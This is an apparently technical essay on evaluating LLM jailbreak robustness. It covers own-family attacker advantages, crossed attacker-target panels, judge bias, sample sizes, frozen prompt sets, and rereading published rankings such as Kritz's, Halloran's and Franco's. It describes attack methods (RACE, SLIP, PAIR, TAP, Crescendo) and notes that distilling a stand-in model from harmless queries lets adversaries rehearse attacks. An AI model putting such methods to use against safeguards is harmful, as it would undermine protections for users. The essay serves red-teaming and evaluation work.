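One argument that an attacker has an advantage against targets from its own family is that related models process text in similar ways, so wording that jailbreaks one may jailbreak the other. This similarity helps only if the attacker can find out what wording would work on itself.

An attacker may also benefit from sharing a model family with its target when it rehearses the target's replies. *Reasoning-Augmented Conversation for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents RACE, a method that uses the same model as attacker and target. Before sending a message, the attacker simulates the target's reply, and it favors messages it predicts the target will not refuse. Ying and colleagues argue that these predictions are more accurate because the attacker and target have a common origin.

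An attacker has an own-family handicap only if it does worse specifically because the target comes from the same family. The usual argument for this handicap, that related models share refusals, doesn't establish such an effect. A developer that trains its models to refuse firmly will get targets that are harder to jailbreak and attackers that are less willing to attack, but those attackers will do badly against every target. A family-specific handicap could arise if the target's refusals resemble the attacker's own output, which might make the attacker more likely to agree with them. It could also arise if the attacker produces only disguises that the family's safety training already covers. Both explanations are plausible, but they are guesses.

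Shared refusals can even make attackers look more effective against targets from their own family. Suppose half the goals concern weapons and half concern misinformation. Target A never gives in on weapons but gives in on 40% of the misinformation goals, and target B does the reverse. The attacker from A's family refuses to write attacks about weapons, and the attacker from B's family refuses to write them about misinformation. Each attacker then succeeds on 20% of all goals against the target from its own family and on none against the other target. If neither attacker refused, all four rates would be 20%. The gap appears because each attacker refuses only the topic on which its own family's target would have resisted anyway, not because it has any insight into that target. Counting the attackers' refusals by topic would reveal this.

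### Measuring the own-family advantage

Family bias can be tested by having two models from different families each attack both themselves and each other. Both attackers and both targets are needed because one target may be easier to break than the other, and one attacker may be better in general.

Suppose each success rate is the sum of the attacker's general strength a, the target's general weakness w and, when the two are related, a family bonus f. For models 1 and 2, the two own-family results add up to

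(a₁ + w₁ + f₁) + (a₂ + w₂ + f₂),

and the two cross-family results add up to

(a₁ + w₂) + (a₂ + w₁).

Subtracting the second sum from the first removes every a and w and leaves f₁ + f₂. Half of that is the average bonus:

own-family advantage = ½ × (own₁ + own₂ − cross₁ − cross₂).

A negative result means that attackers do worse against targets from their own family. With more than two models, the equivalent calculation is the average of all same-family results minus the average of all cross-family results, as long as every model attacks every target. Jain and colleagues ran a full grid of this kind, with nine combinations of frontier models.

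Kritz and colleagues, who got commercial models to act as attackers, published the four success rates needed to test for same-family bias with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each measured on 200 HarmBench goals.

| Attacker | Gemini as target | Sonnet as target |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.5% | 14.5% |

The own-family advantage is ½ × (91.0 + 14.5 − 24.0 − 81.5), which is exactly zero.

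Gemini did 9.5 points better than the other attacker against both Gemini and Sonnet, and the simplest explanation is that it was the better attacker. Testing only one target would have been misleading, because being related to the target would have looked like an advantage against Gemini and a handicap against Sonnet.

Kritz and colleagues also report that at least one of the two attackers succeeded on 96.5% of goals against Gemini and 29.5% against Sonnet. This means that against each target, Gemini alone succeeded on 30 of the 200 goals and Sonnet alone on 11. Neither attacker had more of these exclusive successes against its own model, as it should have if it had special insight into that model. Running Sonnet against itself was still useful, because its 11 exclusive successes raised the lower bound on its vulnerability from 24.0% to 29.5%.

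A result of exactly zero is partly luck. If the four results are independent, the standard error is about 2.6 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a five-point handicap to a five-point advantage. The formula also gives only the average for the two families, so an advantage for Gemini could cancel a handicap for Sonnet. Targets from other families can help separate the two. Gemini outperformed Sonnet by an average of 2.5 points against GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, compared with 9.5 points when the target was Gemini or Sonnet. If these differences were accurate, they would imply a seven-point advantage for Gemini against itself and a seven-point handicap for Sonnet. But both are within sampling error, and success rates above 90% against GPT-4o and Llama left Gemini little room for a bigger lead.

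### Percentage points or odds

The result also depends on the scale. On the logit (log-odds) scale used for the capability curve, the own-family advantage in the Gemini and Sonnet data is +0.10, with a standard error of about 0.20. That would multiply the odds of success by 1.1, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The choice of scale matters more when the targets differ greatly in robustness and one attacker is much stronger. Suppose attackers 1 and 2 succeed 90% and 75% of the time against target 1, a weak model, and 50% and 25% of the time against target 2, a more robust one. The own-family advantage is ½ × (90 + 25 − 50 − 75) = −5 in percentage points, but zero in logits, because attacker 1's odds of success are three times attacker 2's against both targets.

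Logits are usually the better scale when some rates are close to 0% or 100%, because a strong attacker can't score much higher than a weak one against a target that nearly every attacker breaks. An evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the results, because the choice can create or remove a small family effect.

### The same calculation for Qwen and Llama

Halloran's experiments with unlocked attackers allow several more estimates, because the two targets, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, also served as attackers. Each result covers 200 goals. For the original models, the advantage is ½ × (41.4 + 61.5 − 47.9 − 59.7), or −2.35 points.

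The next table repeats this for the unlocked attackers and the reasoning counterparts, against the two original targets. In the last column, Qwen2.5 14B replaces Qwen3 4B as the Qwen attacker, so the two Qwen models are related but not the same.

| Version of the attackers | Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −2.35 | −7.70 |
| Abliterated | +2.75 | −7.35 |
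| Jailbreak-tuned | +9.20 | +8.15 |
| Reasoning, original | +4.80 | −3.50 |
| Reasoning, abliterated | +5.55 | −2.35 |
| Reasoning, jailbreak-tuned | −2.05 | −4.25 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so most are compatible with no effect. The +9.20 for the jailbreak-tuned models is about 2.7 standard errors from zero, but six independent tests with no real effect would produce at least one result this extreme about 5% of the time. The +9.20 is therefore weak evidence of an advantage, particularly as the corresponding figure for the reasoning models is slightly negative.

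The averages in the two columns also have opposite signs. The average is +3.0 points when the Qwen attacker is Qwen3 4B or its reasoning counterpart, and −2.8 points when it is Qwen2.5 14B or its counterpart. An attacker may benefit from being nearly the same model as the target but not from sharing a developer. Alternatively, the difference may have nothing to do with family, and Qwen2.5 14B's style of attack may suit Llama better. Two targets are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

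A copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored every reply, which could also bias the result. If the scorer is equally lenient towards all replies from the Llama target, the subtraction removes that leniency along with the target's general weakness. It also removes any bias towards all replies that a Llama attacker obtains, so only a bias that depends on the pairing remains. Such a bias could arise when Llama attacks Llama, the only one of the four pairings in which the attacker, target and scorer are all the same model. Scoring errors could also hide a real advantage, because a reply that the scorer wrongly marks as harmful gives no information about the attacker.

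When success rates are near 50%, an evaluator would need nearly 800 goals for each of the four pairings to reliably detect a true advantage of five percentage points. That is about twice the number of text goals in HarmBench. Family effects of this size could therefore be common but go undetected in studies of the usual size. An effect of 20 percentage points would be clear with 200 goals, and neither study has found one.

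### Similar models and shared weaknesses

The argument for a same-family advantage relies partly on the claim that similar models are vulnerable to the same prompts, and there is better evidence for that claim. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They sent each model 10,329 ready-made jailbreak prompts, which combined 33 techniques with 313 harmful requests, and collected ten replies to each prompt.

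To measure how similar two models are, they used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others whose internal representations in each model were closest to its own. Two models count as similar if these lists of neighbours overlap a lot. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure doesn't just reflect similar habits of refusing.

Angell and colleagues then tested how well a prompt's strength against one model predicted whether it would succeed against another, using 380 ordered pairs of models. The prediction was never poor when the two models were very similar, but it was sometimes good for dissimilar models too, so similarity seems to be sufficient for shared weaknesses but not necessary. Similarity and prediction quality were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

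A correlation like this could have other causes, such as similar safety training. To test this, Angell and colleagues made pairs of models more similar and measured what changed. They trained a student model from one family to imitate a teacher from another, using the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The training data also included the student's own refusals of harmful requests, so that it would keep refusing them. In one pair, with Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42.

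After the training, jailbreaks that worked on the student worked better on the teacher in all three pairs. This held for both the ready-made prompts and new ones optimised using the student's weights. The teacher never received a harmful request during the training. An adversary could therefore use harmless questions to build a stand-in for a commercial model and practise attacks on it.

The researchers found that distilling one model into another from the same family hardly changed how similar the two models were, perhaps because they were already about as similar as this training could make them. Family is therefore a rough guide to similarity, but distillation can make models from different families just as similar. An evaluator who avoids attackers from the target's family may still pick one that was trained on the target's outputs.

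These experiments transferred prompts between models rather than having one model write attacks on another, so they can't show an own-family advantage in the usual sense. An attacker in PAIR or Crescendo doesn't test its messages on itself, so even sharing all of the target's weaknesses may not help it identify them. The finding matters most for methods that first test prompts on a substitute model, and for evaluators who build a prompt set on one model and reuse it on others.

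*Jailbreak Distillation* addresses that last practice. It builds a fixed benchmark by running attacks on four small development models (two Llama models, a Gemma and an OLMo) and keeping the prompts that work on most of them. For multi-turn attacks, the saved conversation includes the development model's replies, which might suit that model better than others. To test this, the researchers took the conversations that one attack method had produced on each of the four models and replayed them on all four. They found no notable difference between how well conversations worked on the model that produced them and on the other three.

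Every model appears as both source and target, so this design can separate a family effect from general strength and weakness. However, the effect here is the benefit of replaying a conversation on the model that produced it, not the benefit of using a related attacker. The result is also compatible with Angell and colleagues' finding, since they saw good transfer between some dissimilar models too.

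The researchers also rebuilt their single-turn benchmark without one family's development models and measured the change in ASR for other models from that family. Without the two Llama development models, the ASR fell from 93.8% to 93.6% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 7.0% to 5.6% for a hardened version of Llama 3 8B. Without the Gemma model, it fell from 90.2% to 88.6% for Gemma 2 27B and from 97.4% to 96.8% for Gemma 3 12B. The researchers concluded that there was no evidence of significant bias.

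All four changes are in the direction you would expect from a family bias, but they are tiny. In the paper's own tests, removing development models also tended to make the benchmark weaker against all models. Isolating a family effect would require subtracting the average change for models from other families, which would probably leave an even smaller effect.

### Studies that cannot isolate a family effect

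Many published results include attackers and targets from the same family but lack the comparisons needed to interpret them. *PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks to study whether an attack can be detected from the course of the conversation. The attacker was always Llama 3.1 8B, which succeeded in 69% of attacks on itself, 48% on GPT-OSS-120B, 80% on Mistral Small 3.2 and 81% on Qwen2.5 7B. The paper calls the attacks on Llama "within-family", although more precisely they are a model attacking itself.

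The 69% could reflect an own-family advantage, a handicap or neither, because there is no second attacker to show how vulnerable Llama is in general. Suppose a Qwen2.5 7B attacker succeeded in 72% of attacks on itself and 60% of attacks on Llama. The own-family advantage would then be ½ × (69 + 72 − 81 − 60), or zero. If it succeeded in only 50% of attacks on Llama, the advantage would be five percentage points, even though the published 69% would be the same.

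Kritz and colleagues' comparison of five attackers has the same problem. GPT-4o did badly as an attacker, but its only target was GPT-4o. Judging by the logs, it seems to have written poor attacks, and it might do so against any target. Attacking its own model could also have put it at a disadvantage, and only tests against other targets could rule this out.

In both RACE and SLIP, the method in Kulshreshtha and colleagues' paper, each model attacks only itself. Neither study tests the same method with a different model as the attacker. A model's score in RACE therefore depends on both its skill as an attacker and its weakness as a target. The success rate on HarmBench was 88.0% for GLM-4 9B and 55.3% for Gemma 2 9B. GLM's higher rate could mean that it is less robust or that it is better at attacking.

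TAP succeeded on 62.5% of the goals against GLM and 55.0% against Gemma, so GLM seems to be a somewhat weaker target. But RACE outperformed TAP by 25.5 points on GLM and by only 0.3 on Gemma, which suggests that GLM's general weakness doesn't explain the whole difference. GLM may have been much better than Gemma at carrying out RACE, or RACE may have suited GLM's weaknesses.

Ying and colleagues also tested RACE without the rehearsal step, and its success rate fell by up to eight points, which is only four requests in the set of 50. This shows at most that rehearsal helps. To show that being from the same family helps, they would have to let the attacker rehearse on an unrelated model and compare the results.

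SLIP relies on the target more than RACE does. The target writes the material for every step, while software chooses the direction and a small GPT model repairs badly formatted output. Kulshreshtha and colleagues report an average ASR of 94.7% on AdvBench across 11 targets, compared with 91.7% for X-Teaming, the best of the methods with separate attacker models. SLIP also needed slightly fewer queries per success, 7.9 compared with 9.5.

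This is good evidence that a model can be used against itself, but not that it attacks itself better than another model would, because SLIP and X-Teaming differ in much more than which model writes the messages. The three-point lead is also uncertain, because the paper gives two different figures for SLIP against an undefended DeepSeek-V3, 98.9% and 88.3%. A fair test of the family effect would use another model to write SLIP's material and leave everything else unchanged.

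These studies matter for worst-case tests even though they don't identify a family effect. Anyone who can query a target can also use it as an attacker, so an evaluator who wants the highest possible ASR should include the target among the attackers, unless it refuses to generate attacks. A family advantage is fair in such a test because a real adversary could exploit it too. It biases the result only when the evaluator compares targets and just one of them has an attacker from its own family.

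### Attackers and targets that trained together

The effect can be much larger when the attacker has trained against the target. In *Not All Turns Matter*, one attacker had trained against GPT-OSS-20B and another against Llama 3.1 8B. The same formula, with the training target in place of the same-family target, gives ½ × (80 + 78 − 57 − 51), or 25 points. Both attackers started from the same Qwen model, so sharing a family with the target can't explain the difference. For evaluators, the models an attacker trained against are therefore a bigger concern than the company that made it.

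In that experiment, only the attackers learned. When the target learns too, the effect can reverse, because the target adapts to the attacker it trains with. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov et al., 2026) presents AdvGame, which trains an attacker and a defender together. In one set of experiments, both start as Qwen2.5 7B. In the other, the defender is Llama 3.1 8B and the attacker is an abliterated version of it, because the original refused to write attacks.

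AdvGame gives the attacker and defender separate weights, whereas the self-play method of Liu and colleagues uses one set of weights for both. Paulus and colleagues argue that sharing weights mixes two incompatible aims. What the model learns as an attacker can carry over into its behaviour as a defender, and it may settle on refusing to attack at all. The defender would then appear to become more robust while facing fewer and fewer real attacks.

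They also object to rewarding the attacker whenever the defender's reply is bad, because the attacker can then win by making the defender produce gibberish. In AdvGame, the attacker wins on a harmful request only if the defender complies, and on a harmless one only if the defender deflects it. A judge also checks that the attacker has kept to the original request, which discourages the attacker from softening it.

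Even with these precautions, a low ASR against the training partner may only mean that the defender has learned to resist that partner's usual attacks, which is the same problem as with GPT-5.6 and GPT-Red. It may also mean that the partner has stopped finding new attacks. Paulus and colleagues therefore also evaluate their defenders on HarmBench and against separate adaptive attacks, and those results are a better measure of robustness.

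A developer can measure the problem by training two attacker-defender pairs separately and then swapping the attackers. Suppose each attacker succeeds on 5% of goals against the defender it trained with, and after the swap the two attackers succeed on 20% and 25%. The formula gives ½ × (5 + 5 − 20 − 25), or −17.5 points, so results from the original pairs would understate the defenders' vulnerability to an equally skilled attacker they hadn't trained against by 17.5 points on average. If both pairs started from the same model and used the same training data, even the swapped attackers might be too similar to the ones the defenders trained against, so an attacker from an unrelated project is a better final test.

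Paulus and colleagues suggest also using the trained attacker to probe other models. It may work well for that, but evaluators shouldn't use it to compare those models with the one it was trained alongside.

### Judges from the target's family

A judge can also be related to the target, as Halloran's Llama scorer was. Ozmen and Majumdar used GPT-OSS-120B as both a target and the only judge, and it ranked as the most robust of their four targets. It also resisted most attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry*, so it may well be robust, but judging its own replies leniently could have lowered its 48% attack success rate. Kritz and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge in the attack loop, even when GPT-4o was the target. Their comparison of Gemini and Sonnet avoids this problem because the loop judge was related to neither.

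The bias could go in either direction. If a model answers a disguised request because it fails to detect the harm, a judge from the same family may miss it too. The measured ASR would then be too low where the target is weakest. The judge might instead rate replies in its own style as clearer and more complete, and so count more of them as successes.

Yong and Bach's results slightly reduce the concern that a related judge will overlook harm. The reasoning models in their study complied with most harmful requests, but labelled 95% to 99% of the same requests as unsafe when asked to classify them. A model can therefore recognise harm that it fails to refuse. However, those requests were undisguised, and a judge has to assess replies to disguised ones.

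A panel of judges reduces the risk only if its members come from different families. Kulshreshtha and colleagues let three models vote on each reply, but two were Llama models, so they could outvote the third when the target was a Llama. Human annotators confirmed 94.2% of a sample of 120 successes, drawn from one GPT and one Llama target. This limits how many of the recorded successes could be false, but the annotators didn't look for jailbreaks that the panel had missed.

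Testing for judge bias takes much less work than testing for attacker bias, because the evaluator can have two judges score the same saved replies without running new attacks. Suppose judge A labels 30% of target A's replies and 40% of target B's replies harmful, while judge B labels 36% and 38%. The formula gives ½ × (30 + 38 − 40 − 36), or −4, so the judges are on average four points more lenient towards their own families. The scores don't show which judge is right about a particular reply, so people have to label a sample of the disputed replies from each target.

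## Designing and reading a comparison across attackers

A crossed panel tests several attackers against every target under the same conditions. This shows how much of a target's score is due to the choice of attacker, which a test with one attacker can't do. The attack success rates form a grid, with a row for each attacker and a column for each target. Panfilov and colleagues tested most pairings of 22 attackers and 29 targets, but three attackers can be enough to show that the ranking of targets changes with the attacker.

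### Running a crossed panel

1. State which adversary the figure will stand for, such as someone with a downloaded model, one good graphics card and 25 attempts per goal. This determines the goals, the number of attempts and the headline summary, so it has to come before any results.
2. Pick at least three attackers that differ in strength and family. One could be an old model that earlier papers used, another the strongest unlocked model available, and a third a model trained to attack. Novikova and colleagues used only Mistral attackers, so their results can't show whether another family would have ranked the targets differently.
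3. Try each attacker on calibration targets, and repair or replace any that fails in the role. An evaluator who drops attackers after seeing their scores in the main test may end up choosing the ranking.
4. Run every attacker on every target with the same goals, number of attempts, judge and settings. Add a row with no attacker, in which the software sends the bare requests as often as an attacker would send its messages.
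5. Label the attacker's turns separately for each pair of models, and calculate bounds for the lost turns.
6. Publish every cell with its number of goals, successes and lost turns, so that readers can calculate whichever summary they need.

The row with no attacker shows how much of a score comes from repetition alone. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreaks, repeating each one unchanged 50 times at a very high randomness setting. They got at least one successful reply for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had reached 88% with about 50 tries, and most had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, but many of those jailbreaks may have been no better than repeating the original request.

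Unequal numbers of attempts can also decide a comparison. In another case that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, one method scored 89% and another 31%, but the first had 392 replies per request to choose from and the second had one. Nguyen and colleagues saw a ranking reverse when they changed the number of replies. Against Vicuna, a rewriting attack with 25 replies beat a fictional-scenario attack with one, 64% to 32%. When both had five replies, the rewriting attack lost, 16% to 66%. The change also reduced the number of separate searches from five to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

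*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a prompt as successful only if it keeps working when repeated, so its success rate falls as the number of repetitions rises. ASR@k rises with k, so a reader who confuses the two measures will misread the result.

The goals need checking too. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities in the 17-jailbreak comparison and judged that only one clearly broke the policy it was meant to test. A target that answers the other nine isn't necessarily unsafe.

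Running three attackers on the same goals costs about three times as much as running one. An evaluator with a budget of 600 conversations per target should usually run three attackers on 200 goals rather than one attacker on 600. Using 600 goals would reduce the smallest detectable difference from about ten points to six, but changing the attacker can move a score by tens of points.

### What the maximum, the mean and a single attacker answer

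The figures in this table are invented. Each of the first three rows gives one attacker's ASR on 200 goals, with the same number of attempts throughout.

| | Target X | Target Y | Target Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 (old and weak) | 10% | 22% | 40% |
| Attacker 2 (strong and unlocked) | 45% | 30% | 65% |
| Attacker 3 (trained to attack) | 28% | 32% | 58% |
| Mean | 28% | 28% | 54% |
| Maximum | 45% | 32% | 65% |
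| Goals broken by at least one attacker | 50% | 64% | 85% |

Z is the least robust target under every attacker, but the order of X and Y depends on the attacker. X looks more robust than Y with attacker 1 and less robust with attacker 2, and they look about equally robust with attacker 3.

A single row shows only how well each target resists that attacker. If the expected adversary resembles attacker 1, X is the better choice, provided X's upper bound for lost turns is still below Y's lower bound. A family relationship between attacker and target could also explain a reversal, so the evaluator should check for an own-family advantage.

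The mean describes performance against this particular panel, and few real adversaries choose their tools at random. It also changes with the mix of attackers. Adding two more attackers with the same scores as attacker 1 would lower X's mean to 21% and Y's to 26%, putting X ahead instead of tied. Row means are more useful because they show which attacker was strongest overall.

The maximum estimates how often the best attacker in the panel succeeds. It suits a worst-case test in which the adversary uses one good tool, and by this measure Y is more robust than X. The last row applies to an adversary who can run all three attackers, and there the order reverses again, with X more robust. The attackers mostly break the same goals on X but different ones on Y, so more goals are broken on Y in total even though it resists each attacker fairly well.

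The values in a published grid may already be maxima over several attack methods. Each cell in Panfilov and colleagues' grid is the highest ASR that any of four attack methods achieved for that pair of models. Comparing a cell with a PAIR-only result would make the target in their grid look weaker than it is.

### Why the maximum rises as attackers join the panel

Adding an attacker can raise but not lower the maximum success rate across attackers or the share of goals that at least one attacker breaks. A target tested by ten attackers will therefore tend to look worse than an equally robust one tested by two. Comparing maxima is fair only if the same attackers tested both targets.

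In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) measured this effect with variants of one attack instead of different attackers. They ran PAIR on 100 HarmBench goals with three sets of instructions for the attacker, Llama 3.1 8B. Against Mistral 7B, the three versions succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of the goals after three rounds, but 88% of the goals were achieved by at least one version. A defender who looked only at the most successful version would have missed 19 vulnerable goals.

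Part of that gain may come from extra attempts, since three versions send three times as many messages as one. The same may be true of the pooled attackers in Jain and colleagues' study.

Judge errors also accumulate as the number of attempts per goal grows. Maple and colleagues tried 36 variants of an attack that teaches the target a code and then sends the request in it. Against Mistral 7B, the best variant succeeded on 81% of the goals and the average variant on 16%, but at least one variant succeeded on every goal. With 36 replies per goal, a judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies could count about half the goals as broken through false alarms alone, so a person should check a sample of the successes before concluding that every goal is vulnerable.

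Chance also raises the maximum ASR, because the top-scoring attacker is often partly lucky. Suppose each attacker has a true ASR of 50% and attacks a different random set of 50 goals. The best of three will score about 56% on average, and the best of ten about 61%. The effect is smaller when all the attackers share the same goals, because an easy set helps all of them. Rerunning the top-scoring attacker on new goals removes the effect.

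### How large a difference has to be

Suppose two targets have attack success rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n goals. If the two measurements are independent, their difference has a standard error of

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n].

Two targets can be told apart at the 95% level only if the measured difference between them is at least 1.96 times its standard error. When both attack success rates are near 50% and each target is tested on 50 goals, that threshold is 1.96 × √(0.5 / 50), or about 20 percentage points.

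| Goals per target | Smallest clear difference near 50% | Smallest clear difference near 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 points | 12 points |
| 100 | 14 points | 8 points |
| 200 | 10 points | 6 points |
| 400 | 7 points | 4 points |

In the invented grid, X and Y appear in opposite orders, with gaps of 12 and 15 points. Each gap is about three standard errors, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 goals, neither gap would be clearly distinguishable from chance.

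A large grid will also contain some differences that look clear only by chance. Three attackers and three targets give nine pairwise comparisons between targets, three for each attacker. If all the targets were equally robust and the comparisons were independent, at least one difference would still pass the test 37% of the time.

When both targets face the same goals, an evaluator can often detect smaller differences by pairing the results. Only the goals with different outcomes on the two targets help show which target is weaker. Suppose an attacker breaks 25 of 50 goals on one target and 17 on another, a difference of 16 points. If all 17 are among the 25, eight goals were broken only on the first target and none only on the second. An exact McNemar test, which calculates how often fair coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven, gives p = 0.008. If 16 goals were broken only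 on the first target and eight only on the second, the success rates are the same but p is 0.15. Papers should therefore publish the results for each goal.

*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) uses this test to compare models before and after defensive training, with Crescendo attacks on the same harmful prompts. For Gemma 4 26B, the attack success rate fell from 73% to 61% (p = 0.003), which is good evidence that the training helped. For Qwen3.6 35B, it went from 28% to 27% (p = 0.82). The figures don't show that Qwen is more robust than Gemma, because each model faced a different attacker (its own original version) and a different judge (one from its own family).

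A p-value also doesn't account for everything that could change if someone repeated the experiment. *The Great Pretender* runs its attacks with five random seeds to measure how much the results vary. That measurement applies only to the attackers tested, and adding goals or seeds can't show what a different attacker would have found.

### Using a frozen set of prompts

An evaluator can build a set of attack prompts once and send it to every target, which avoids running attackers during the test. *Jailbreak Distillation* starts with the 200 standard HarmBench goals and four small development models. For its single-turn set, the researchers ran four attack methods, including TAP and PAP, to produce a large pool of candidate prompts. They kept the 500 that worked on the most development models. They built a multi-turn set the same way from four other methods.

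On ten models not used to build the single-turn set, an average of 81.8% of its prompts worked, compared with 53.1% of prompts chosen at random from the pool. But the prompts that work best aren't necessarily the best for comparing targets. This set left out 45 of the 200 goals and gave clearly different scores for only 71% of the pairs of models, compared with 76% for plain HarmBench requests. Choosing the best prompts for each goal in turn covered every goal and separated 84% of the pairs, although fewer of the prompts worked (73.3%).

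A frozen set is useful for ranking targets because no attacker can refuse or drift during the test, every target receives the same messages, and each new target needs only 500 queries. The rankings were also fairly stable. When the researchers rebuilt the set without any of the original 500 prompts, the rank correlation with the original ranking was 0.82, meaning 4 of the 45 pairs of models changed order. However, the new prompts came from the same methods and development models, so this result doesn't show whether other attackers would produce the same ranking.

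The set inherits the limits of the models that produced it. If an attacker refused certain goals when the researchers built the pool, its refusals affect every later comparison. The selection also favours weaknesses that the development models share, so a target with unusual weaknesses may look robust.

The prompts can't adapt to a target either. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* shows how badly fixed attacks can do. Six fixed ways of disguising a request, such as encoding it, succeeded in 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. Adaptive attacks with TAP succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0% of goals, respectively. The prompts in *Jailbreak Distillation* are much stronger than simple encodings, but a developer could train a model to refuse them once they are public. A frozen set works well for frequent comparisons between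 versions, but a claim about worst-case robustness still needs live attackers. *Jailbreak Distillation* likewise says that its benchmark doesn't replace red teaming.

### When to measure again

A low attack success rate can become outdated when a better attacker appears, but an earlier successful jailbreak remains valid as long as the target model is unchanged.

Panfilov and colleagues recommend re-evaluating deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open model appears. On their curve, the odds of a successful attack roughly double when the attacker's odds of a correct exam answer rise by half (1.5^1.73 ≈ 2), so a rise of that size could count as "substantially stronger." For an attacker that scores 62% on MMLU-Pro, this means a successor that scores about 71%. The rule is rough, and it fails for attackers with special training. A more direct trigger for re-evaluation is a new attacker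 that clearly beats the old one on a calibration target.

New attack methods are a reason to measure robustness again, even if the attacker model stays the same. *GPT-Red* reports that OpenAI's attacker found a new kind of prompt injection, which another group discovered independently. Tests that didn't include it may now understate how often prompt injection succeeds, and outsiders can use the same idea even though GPT-Red is kept internal.

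The first rerun can be small. If the old ASR was 5%, 50 goals are usually enough to reveal a rise to 25%. After a change that large, every target in the comparison needs to be rerun with the new attacker, since updating only one would mix results from different attackers. Rebuilding a frozen set also means rerunning every target.

### Questions for a published claim

Franco's red-team study, which showed that fixed disguises work poorly, also ranks three Claude models by robustness. Fable 5 ranks first with an ASR of 2.72%, followed by Opus 4.8 with 5.76% and Fable 5.1 with 8.19%. The table applies a reader's main questions to this ranking.

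| Question | Answer for this ranking |
|---|---|
| Which adversary does the figure represent? | An outsider with ordinary access to the target and an unlocked open model |
| Did every target face the same attackers? | No. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced an older Qwen model, and Fable 5.1 a newer one |
| Were the goals and methods the same? | Yes, 7,826 goals with TAP and PAP. The ranking leaves out the incomplete PAIR results |
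| What does the percentage count? | Successful attempts, with TAP and PAP pooled |
| Who decided what was harmful? | Five models from five companies, at least four of which had to agree |
| Could the differences be chance? | No. Even the smaller gap is at least six standard errors |

Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is well supported, because both faced the same attacker and the order holds however many of the five judges have to agree. The reason is less clear. Fable 5 returned some text in 56% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 91%. Among the TAP attempts that got a reply, the success rates were almost equal, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Franco concludes that Fable 5 mostly avoided TAP attacks by declining to engage. That still protects against an adversary, who gets nothing from an empty reply. But an empty reply could come from the model's refusal, a separate filter or a service error, and only a refusal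 is evidence about the model itself. The two models also answered different prompts, so their success rates among answered attempts aren't directly comparable.

Fable 5.1's last place is much less certain. The headline figure is in effect the mean of the two methods, and PAP did much better against Fable 5.1 (7.6%) than against Opus 4.8 (3.0%). TAP was the stronger method against both models, with success rates of 8.75% against Fable 5.1 and 8.52% against Opus 4.8. The difference is 18 successes in 7,826 attempts, well within sampling error, so the models tie when compared by the highest attack success rate against each. Only Fable 5.1 faced the newer attacker, so Opus 4.8 might even do worse than Fable 5.1 if both faced the same one.

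The order of these two models also depends on the judges and the topic. If one judge is enough to count an attack as successful, Opus 4.8 becomes the least robust, with an attack success rate of 10.4% compared with 9.9% for Fable 5.1. On cybersecurity goals, the attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 1.2% against Fable 5.1, so a company worried mainly about malware should prefer Fable 5.1. Franco also warns against naming a single most robust model.

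Rerunning the two older targets with the newer attacker would require only about 1,100 of the 7,826 goals per target. At success rates of around 7%, that would usually be enough to detect a difference of three percentage points.
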